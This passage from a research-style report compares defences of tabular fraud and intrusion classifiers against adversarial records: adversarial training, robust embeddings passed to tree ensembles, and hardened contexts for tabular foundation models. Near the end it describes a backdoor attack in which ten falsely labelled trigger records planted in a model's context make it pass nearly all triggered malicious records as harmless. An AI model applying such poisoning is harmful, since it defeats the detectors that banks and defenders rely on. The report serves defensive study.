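| GOGGLE | 32.0% | 66.1% | 69.1% |
| TableGAN | 47.9% | 55.5% | 66.1% |
| TVAE | 64.3% | 59.8% | 71.1% |
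| WGAN | 40.2% | 54.7% | 67.6% |

GOGGLE was the best source for phishing and the worst for loans, where it halved the score. CTGAN's 100% on the hospital data is uninformative because that network flagged every patient.

Simonetto and colleagues found that no source of synthetic records was best in every case. They also found that clean and attacked accuracy were correlated after adversarial training, at 0.76 on loans compared with 0.15 after ordinary training. But both measures cover only the critical class, so a network that flags more records tends to score higher on both. This makes the correlation a poor reason to skip the attack test.

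Results on card data also depended on the dataset. In Tan and colleagues' simulated attacks, FGSM training was the best form of adversarial training on the European cards and the worst on IEEE-CIS. This is a reason for fraud teams to test a published recipe on their own features before adopting it.

### Passing robustness to trees

Robustness can transfer from a neural network to a tree ensemble when both use the same features. Kireev and colleagues transferred it through robust embeddings, which they call universal. They first sorted numerical features into ten bins, so the method treats every feature as categorical.

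Ordinary adversarial training spreads robustness across a whole network, but the trees receive only the first layer, the embeddings. The researchers therefore alternated between training the later layers on unaltered records and training the embeddings on altered records while the later layers were held fixed. The second step forced the embeddings to provide the robustness.

They tested each part of the method on bank-account applications, using boosted stumps (trees with a single split). The table gives accuracy on unaltered records, then accuracy under attack. The merged columns use one of the stronger merging settings.

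| Embeddings | Unmerged: clean | Attacked | Merged: clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating training | 74.9% | 48.3% | 71.6% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 74.3% | 48.3% | 70.8% | 53.3% |
| Random numbers | 74.5% | 49.1% | 71.7% | 44.7% |

Even the best embeddings gave the stumps no protection without merging. Merging random embeddings didn't help either, so the protection came from merging categories that the network had learned to treat alike.

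The embeddings worked for several types of tree ensemble. On IEEE-CIS, they raised a random forest's accuracy under attack from 48.0% to 81.0% and lowered its clean accuracy from 83.6% to 81.0%. For CatBoost, another boosting method, accuracy rose from 51.1% to 72.0% under attack and fell by only 0.4 points on clean data.

The embeddings were less useful in a neural network. Putting them into a TabNet trained on clean IEEE-CIS data raised its accuracy under attack from 40.1% to 61.9% but cut its accuracy on clean data from 79.0% to 69.0%. Training TabNet directly on adversarial examples gave 72.6% under attack and 74.9% on clean data.

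The embeddings are "universal" across models, but Kireev and colleagues trained separate ones for each dataset, and a new column or email domain would have no embedding until retraining. The loss of clean accuracy from making a model robust also varied with the features. For LightGBM, it was about three times as large on the bank-account data as on IEEE-CIS. The fraudster could change only three fields in IEEE-CIS, while the mutable fields in the bank-account data included income, address, phone and device details. More of the useful information in the bank-account data was probably in fields that applicants could falsify.

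Rebuilding the embeddings may be more practical than hoping the old ones carry over. For IEEE-CIS, training the embeddings took 9.5 minutes, and training the stumps on them took about four seconds. An earlier method that hardened the stumps directly took almost four hours. A team could retrain after each feature change, but it would also need new figures for what it costs fraudsters to alter the fields they can change.

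### Foundation models for tables

Tabular foundation models are neural networks pretrained on huge numbers of synthetic tables. A bank gives the model labelled records, called the context, along with the payments to score. The model can then make predictions on a new set of columns without further training. This makes these models a natural place to look for robustness that survives a change of features, but they are easy to fool as released.

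Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues attacked two tabular foundation models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, on three of the *TabularBench* datasets (*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, 2025). They also attacked XGBoost and a random forest, which were not attacked in the original benchmark. The table shows the share of the critical class that each undefended model caught under CAA.

| Model | Loans | Phishing | Hospital |
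|---|---|---|---|
| STG | 52.6% | 56.9% | 63.6% |
| Random forest | 27.5% | 48.3% | 11.0% |
| XGBoost | 10.3% | 16.3% | 35.7% |
| TabPFNv2 | 9.0% | 25.2% | 30.8% |
| TabICL | 10.2% | 20.2% | 30.5% |

The ranking of the two tree ensembles reverses between datasets, as it did for the hardened networks. The forest's score on loans is also too high, because the direct attack missed many successful changes. Attacks that the researchers built on VIME, a neural network, left the forest catching only 6.5% of bad loans. Here, weaknesses carried over from a network to the trees without the careful training that robust embeddings require.

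#### Changing the weights or the context

Djilani and colleagues tried two defences. Adversarial fine-tuning splits the labelled records into a temporary context and a set to attack, then updates the model's weights on the altered records. Adversarial in-context learning keeps the weights fixed and adds the altered records, with their true labels, to the context. Later rounds therefore attack a model whose context already contains examples of earlier attacks.

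Changing the context worked better, raising the share caught under attack on loans from 9.9% to 41.2%. Djilani and colleagues compare this with 81.5% for an adversarially trained STG, but that result may also come with many false alarms. It is close to the 81.2% that *TabularBench* reports for an STG trained with CTGAN records, which flagged about 58% of good loans. If this is the same network, the gap between the two defences may partly reflect how many loans each flags.

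A hardened context consists of records with particular columns, so a bank would have to rebuild it whenever the features changed. Fine-tuned weights could in principle carry robustness to a new table, but success on the original table would not show that they do. The context in these experiments was also limited to 10,000 records. A random sample of that size from the European card data would contain about 17 frauds, so a bank would need to select extra frauds before hardening the context.

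#### Later attacks

Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) attacked TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and XGBoost on network-intrusion data in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, running PGD on a surrogate network for each model. The attack beat random noise with the same limit in most settings.

Fok and colleagues' card test lacked such a control. But the control's noise moved each feature by only ε/2 on average, while PGD could move it by up to ε, so part of PGD's advantage may come from making larger changes. The attack could also change every feature, so its records may not correspond to traffic anyone could send.

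Attackers can also target the context. Nassiri and colleagues planted ten falsely labelled records containing a trigger pattern in a context of 2,000. TabPFN-2.5 then classified 95.9% of malicious records containing that trigger as harmless, and TabICL 99.7%. A bank that updates its context with recent payments would need to protect the labels on those payments, even if it had hardened the model against evasion.

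#### Other meanings of "robust"

Some work on robust foundation models improves ordinary prediction but doesn't show that the model resists altered records. *Robust Tabular Foundation Models* (Peroni, Le and Sheinin, 2025) continued training TabPFN on synthetic datasets chosen because they were difficult for the model. A later version, *RAD-TFM* (Peroni, Le and Sheinin, 2026), also matched the synthetic data to a particular domain and reported gains of up to 10.8 percentage points in mean normalised AUC over the strongest alternative.

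*Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) examines how adding correlated features to a table affects TabPFN's performance. It suggests that training on synthetic tables with missing values, outliers and uninformative columns may have helped. Even if a model ignores a useless new column, a fraudster could still evade detection by changing a useful one. Testing this would require attacking individual records before and after adding the new columns.
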